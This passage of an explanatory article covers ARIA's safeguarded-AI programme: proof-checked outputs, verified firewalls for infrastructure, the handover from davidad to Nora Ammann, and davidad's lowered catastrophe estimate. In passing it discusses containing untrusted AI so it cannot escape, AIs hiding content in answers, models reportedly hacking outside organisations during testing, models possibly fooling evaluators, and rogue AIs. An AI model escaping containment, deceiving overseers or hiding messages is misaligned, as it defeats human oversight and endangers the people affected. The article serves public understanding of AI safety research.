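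This was a reasonable bet on AI's ability to write programs and proofs, which has continued to improve quickly. The bet is less convincing for world models and specifications, because a proof checker can't test whether either fits reality. Nora Ammann accepts in her 2026 thesis for the programme that people will have to place more of their trust in these parts as AI takes over the proving. She plans tools to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. She also lists as an open question how much help the programme can get from AI systems that may not be fully reliable.

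ARIA gave a different reason for dropping the next round of applications in areas such as energy and medicine. The round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to give customers access to AI, by providing them with checked solutions instead of letting them chat with a general-purpose model. This would have reduced risk most if developers had kept their most dangerous models off the open market, but ARIA concluded that they had not.

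### Why cybersecurity comes first

In November 2025, davidad's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use internet connections in place of dedicated wires. He cited HACMS as proof that formal verification could make software much more secure, and hoped AI would make verification faster and cheaper.

Proofs seem to become useful first where modellers can include every possibility. A firewall, like a microkernel, suits this approach. Engineers can state precisely what it should let through, and an attacker on the internet can reach it only by sending data, so a proof can cover every possible sequence of data, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that a new water additive might do to pipes and people.

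But a verified firewall serves a different purpose from the original gatekeeper. It would help protect a power grid from an attack by somebody else's AI, though it wouldn't show that an AI is safe to run the grid.

ARIA's first call for cybersecurity projects closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA has since opened another that accepts applications at any time. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a central red team will attack each system. ARIA had not announced the winners of the first call when it opened the second, so there are no results from this work yet.

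Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For the climate, epidemics and the economy, she has the more modest aim of models that people can audit and use to make decisions, not AI that acts on its own with a certificate. She suggests that it may be necessary to check such models for consistency instead of correctness.

### Does any system meet the full definition?

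No published system appears to meet the full definition of guaranteed safe AI outside a narrow domain. Within one, even a small neural network that steadies a simulated drone can qualify, if someone proves that it is stable in a stated model. The HACMS aircraft had formal models, specifications and proofs, but these covered conventional software. LawZero has published a safety argument for its Predictor, but no test of a working version.

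The changes to the programme are weak evidence about whether the original requirement can be met. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award before anyone had built the complete gatekeeper, and it dropped the next round of industrial applications before anyone could have tried the gatekeeper on a real grid or supply chain. The changes do show that davidad misjudged how quickly general-purpose AI would improve and how developers would release it. His critics asked for an early, small-scale demonstration, and the changes don't provide one.

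### What davidad thinks now

Davidad handed the programme over to Ammann in spring 2026 and became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as normal, since the agency's programme directors usually serve three years and he had served almost that long. He has said publicly that his views have changed, but the handover alone is little evidence of how confident he is in the plan.

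On the podcast, he described the programme's aim as taking an AI that isn't safe and treating it "kind of like uranium". Engineers would keep the AI in a container, have it produce software or small neural networks, and release only the products that come with a proof. This is easier than proving that the AI itself is safe, because the proof has to cover only the product. But the container must also keep the AI from getting out, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that leading models have hacked outside organisations, including governments, during testing.

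Ammann suggests that an AI that might hide something in its answers be given only tasks specified so tightly that just one answer is acceptable. According to the podcast notes, davidad estimates that 5 to 12% of GDP could eventually depend on such tasks. Even if he is right, at least 88% of the economy would need some other kind of protection.

The bigger change concerns uncontained AI. According to the podcast notes, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 70% in 2022, and he now puts it at "less than five percent". In a dialogue quoted in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, he argues that the most efficient way for an AI to become good at strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent. He thinks recent models have learned what it means to be good and don't merely imitate people's values. He says this makes alignment "much much easier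 than I had thought".

He still expects some AI systems to go rogue. He hopes that a larger number of well-behaved ones will form a coalition against them, and that formal proofs will help its members trust one another. Proofs would then support cooperation between AI systems that are already mostly good, whereas in 2022 he wanted proofs to protect people even from a policy that was trying to deceive its developers.

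Davidad's evidence comes largely from long conversations with the models, and he admits that he "can't even transfer" this kind of evidence. Vendrov sees two possibilities: either davidad is right and the technical problem is basically solved, or the models have fooled one of the people who understood the danger best. A less dramatic possibility is that today's models usually behave well but later ones won't. Someone replying to Vendrov makes a similar point, asking how anyone could have enough evidence that the good behaviour would survive a major change in how developers build AI.

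Others don't have to accept davidad's new estimate, and it isn't an argument that his old plan was unworkable. He valued a guarantee partly because people can misjudge an AI from its behavior. That reason still applies to anyone who isn't convinced by his conversations.

### Who would insist on a proof?

The original plan also needed developers to accept a slower and more expensive way of using AI. Because timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, Ammann focuses more on helping society withstand attacks and accidents. In davidad's 2024 model, two competing developers race if they stop expecting an agreement.

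According to the podcast notes, davidad's own pessimism comes from China's effort to make advanced chips without imported machines, which he thinks ended the prospect of everyone slowing down together. He thinks countries could still make a narrower deal to restrict dangerous uses and keep the most capable models behind filters instead of letting anyone download them.

Governments could also create demand for proofs without an international treaty. DARPA hoped that military contracts would start to require them, and that companies would then use the same skills to make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. Fisher and colleagues add that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. If companies in some industries had to pay for the damage these flaws cause, verification might become a very good investment.

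The UK has not gone that far. In October 2026, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to use AI to find weaknesses in government systems and to consider new rules on reporting serious AI incidents. He mentioned that the country could develop AI verification in future. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objects that the plans contain no new regulatory power, no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers". An AI company could therefore ignore ARIA's tools even if they worked.
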